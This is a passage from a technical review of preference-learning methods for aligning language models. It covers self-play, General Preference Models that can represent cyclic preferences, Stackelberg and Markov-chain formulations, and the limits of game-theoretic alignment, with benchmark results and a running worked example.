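Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. They kept refitting the baseline's reward model during training, which makes the baseline stronger than one whose reward model is fitted once.

In the simplest test, three sub-populations had different preferences that together formed a cycle over three options. Swamy and colleagues varied the sizes of the groups and calculated the exact maximal lottery each time. SPO's choices, averaged over 50 million steps, matched it almost exactly. The baseline typically ended up giving one option nearly all the probability. In theory, refitting the reward model often enough should reproduce SPO's changing reward, but training became unstable when they updated the model more often.

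The second test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it around the center. Within a slice, the run that ended further from the center won, up to a limit. No direction is best, so the equilibrium should cover all directions equally. During training, the robot's end position swept out full circles with a radius of about 10. This matches the equilibrium on average, but only because the direction the policy favored changed over time, as the policy at any one moment did not spread its runs around the circle.

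SPO also learned at least as efficiently as the baseline on ordinary robot tasks, where a true reward determined every preference. In one set of experiments, it used 1 million comparisons and the baseline used 2.5 million.

The results were less favorable when Swamy and colleagues flipped a share of the labels at random. SPO kept up with the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages over many noisy labels, whereas SPO acts on each batch of comparisons directly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap. The result is important for RLHF because its labels are certain to be noisy, while strong cycles may not occur.

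In a final test, the robot had to earn as much reward as possible while staying under a limit in the last quarter of each run. SPO did this consistently, while the baseline often struggled. But the baseline's reward model scored each moment separately and added up the scores. A single score for the whole run could represent the same rule, so this result is weak evidence about reward models that score a complete response.

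### Preference models that can represent cycles

A preference model that reads two responses together can represent any cycle, but ranking 16 responses takes 120 readings, one for each pair, compared with 16 for a reward model. Its estimate can also change when the two responses switch places.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* with the *General Preference Model*, which processes each response once and converts it into a list of numbers. In the simplest form, each response i has two numbers, u(i) and v(i), and the log-odds of i beating j are u(i)v(j) − v(i)u(j), the formula that Bertrand and colleagues used for games. For the ten annotators, the following values reproduce all three preference probabilities, apart from rounding.

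| Response | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.39 |
| C | −0.29 | −0.41 |

For example, the log-odds of B over C are 0 × (−0.41) − 1.39 × (−0.29) = 0.40, which corresponds to a probability of 60 percent. The full model uses several such pairs of numbers and weights each pair according to the prompt. Swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the result, so the predicted preference does not depend on their order.

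Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with artificial cycles, for example by preferring honest responses to truthful ones, truthful to helpful, and helpful to honest. The General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score, got between 50 and 63 percent right. Such scores can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle like this, so 63 percent is close to the maximum. The test shows that the General Preference Model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show whether real preferences contain them.

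On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the General Preference Model raised accuracy from 74.9 to 82.3 percent with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6 to 91.9 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench consists of separate pairs, each with one better response, so a single score per response could in principle rank every pair correctly. The gain must therefore come from something other than the ability to represent cycles, such as the extra flexibility of using several numbers per response.

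Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, with two numbers per response, this design cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. If each response is an arrow in the plane, it beats only arrows less than half a turn away on one side, but the arrows in a cycle go all the way around. Using more numbers helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that, however many are used, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent an overall winner.

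Their *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model* adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

log-odds of y over y′ = r(y) − r(y′) + cyclic part

A response with a high enough score can now beat every response in a cycle. Huang and colleagues report consistent improvements over both earlier models on RewardBench 2, for example 1.23 percentage points with a 2-billion-parameter base model. They also trained policies with a self-play method that starts with the score and gradually adds the cyclic part. The best policy reached a length-corrected 44.75 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.8 percent on Arena-Hard.

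*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that transitive preferences can also have a cyclic part, so a better fit from the cyclic part would not prove that majorities form a cycle. The reported gains were particularly clear on questions with several equally good answers, which also suggests that they come from something other than majority cycles.

### Leaders, followers and chains

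The game assumes a hostile opponent, which a chatbot's users don't face. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that this assumption makes Nash learning more pessimistic than reward-based training and that the pessimism may not suit generative models. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, add that random answers are undesirable where consistency matters. Both papers use games in which the players move in turn.

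In Pásztor and colleagues' version, a *leader* gives a response, and a *follower* sees it and tries to give a better one. The leader therefore looks for the response that does best against its strongest rival. For the ten annotators, A and C are equally good choices, because each wins 40 percent of the time against its strongest rival, while B wins only 20 percent. The follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A. Neither player needs to randomize.

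This design suits users who can ask for another answer. If the leader gives A and the follower gives C, 80 percent of the annotators see their favorite within two tries. A third try gives B, and the rest see theirs. Independent draws from the maximal lottery would show people their favorite 55 percent of the time within two tries and 67 percent within three. The advantage depends on the leader's choice, because if the leader gives C and the follower gives B, only 60 percent see their favorite within two tries.

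Pásztor and colleagues trained one small language model to play both leader and follower, with a different prompt for each. A preference model fitted to human ratings judged the results. The leader's answers tied with those from Nash learning. The follower's answers beat those from Nash learning 59 percent of the time and the leader's 60.5 percent of the time. The follower also improved the answers of models it had not trained with.

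In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.8 percent to 35.0 percent for the leader and 44.6 percent for the follower. But on instructions that a program can check, such as length limits, the follower's accuracy fell from the starting model's 67.5 percent to 61.9 percent, while the leader's rose to 71.7 percent. Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the follower's longer prompt caused this, because the starting model showed a similar drop when they used it as a follower before training.

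Koriyama and Liang remove the opponent altogether. Their method takes a response x and replaces it with a response y, chosen with probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(log-odds of y over x)

Repeating this step forms a *Markov chain*, a random process in which each move depends only on the current state. They prove that its distribution converges exponentially fast, and faster when preferences are close to additive. For the ten annotators, starting from equal probabilities, the first step gives A 42.7 percent of the time, B 24.7 percent and C 32.6 percent, almost the same as the standard reward model at β = 1. The chain settles at 39, 25 and 36 percent, so it moves only part of the way from the reward model's result toward the maximal lottery.

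Koriyama and Liang explain the resemblance after one step. They prove that when preferences are nearly additive, the first step of both the chain and a similar algorithm for Nash learning approximates training on a score equal to each response's average log-odds. Cycles affect the result only from the second step on, and steps after the second add little, so two rounds should capture most of the benefit when preferences are close to additive.

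Other work tries to reach the unpenalized equilibrium faster. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an algorithm that uses the latest feedback to predict the opponent's next move. After an initial period, the current policy's error shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so the algorithm doesn't need to average over earlier policies. With mirror descent, reducing the error tenfold can take a hundred times as many steps.

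The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. The ten annotators meet this condition, but no group with a Condorcet winner does. The condition is also implausible over all possible text, because nearly every string of words is nonsense to which no equilibrium would give any probability.

### Errors in the preference model

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that if a Condorcet winner exists, the game's equilibrium selects it as long as the preference model gets the direction of every majority right and treats a response as tied with itself. This holds even if the model's estimates of the majorities' sizes are badly wrong.

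It is hard to learn which response the majority prefers when the vote is close. If 51 percent of the population prefers y to y′, a sample of 100 labels shows a majority for y′ about 38 percent of the time. The equilibrium then switches from always giving y to always giving y′. The game therefore does not solve the problem Swamy and colleagues raised, in which a tiny error in a reward model leaves half of an evenly divided population unsatisfied. With an exactly even split, every mix of the two responses is an equilibrium, but any error in the estimated split makes always giving one response the only equilibrium.

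The KL penalty helps prevent policy collapse when the majority is slim. For two responses, Nash learning changes a response's starting log-odds by (P − ½)/β, where P is its win rate against the other response and β is the weight of the penalty. At β = 0.1, a 51 percent majority raises the preferred response's probability from 50 to 52.5 percent. IPO gives the same result for two responses, so the protection comes from using win rates with a penalty rather than from the game formulation.

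Shi and colleagues also ask whether a different payoff could make the policy match the population's preferences, so that a response preferred by 60 percent of people is given 60 percent of the time. They let the payoff be almost any function of the preference probabilities. Using log-odds changes the ten annotators' mix only slightly, to about 18, 18 and 63 percent. Counting every majority as equally large gives each response a third. But Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth function guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches the desired proportions, even when the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences perfectly. An equilibrium mix therefore shouldn't be read as a survey of opinion. The ten annotators' equilibrium gives A only 20 percent of the time, although four of them rank A first.

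Horwitz and colleagues instead criticize the game for using average win rates, because a policy that occasionally gives a terrible answer can then look the same as one that never does. They replace the average with measures that put more weight on bad outcomes, and report safer answers with no significant loss in overall win rate.

### Where the gains on language models come from

Self-play methods differ from standard RLHF in that they allow for cyclic preferences and keep collecting comparisons of the policy's newest responses. Either difference could explain their results, and experiments by Zhang and colleagues help to separate the two. The team trained Meta's Llama 3 8B for three rounds, generating new responses in each round. They used SPPO, a self-play method for language models, and their own variant, GPO, which replaces win rates with log-odds. With each method, they compared an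 ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with the General Preference Model.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after the third round. The starting model's win rate was 23 percent, with or without the correction for length.

| Method and size of the judge model | Bradley-Terry, length-corrected | General Preference Model, length-corrected | Bradley-Terry, uncorrected | General Preference Model, uncorrected |
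|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 40.0 | 36.1 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| GPO, 2B | 42.2 | 37.7 | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| SPPO, 8B | 42.6 | 39.5 | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| GPO, 8B | 40.4 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 41.5 |

Training with an ordinary score raised the length-corrected win rate by 17 to 20 points. Replacing the score with the General Preference Model, which can represent cycles, lowered that rate in all four rows, and in 10 of the 12 comparisons across all three rounds. Policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher uncorrected win rates throughout, but they also wrote longer answers, averaging 3,249 tokens in the last row compared with 1,969 for the policy trained on a score. AI judges tend to favor long answers, so length probably explains much of the apparent advantage.

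These results suggest that most of the improvement doesn't depend on representing cycles. They don't prove that fresh responses cause it, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train another model for equally long on a fixed set of responses. The cause of Huang and colleagues' higher scores is also uncertain, since their best system changed both the preference model and the training schedule. Hu and colleagues' image method is similarly ambiguous because, although they derive it from the game, its final loss applies the same logistic function as DPO to pairs of newly generated images.

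A clearer test would train policies under all four combinations of fixed or fresh responses with a score or a preference model that can represent cycles. It would also need prompts for which repeated human comparisons had shown a strong cycle, and human judges to compare the resulting policies.
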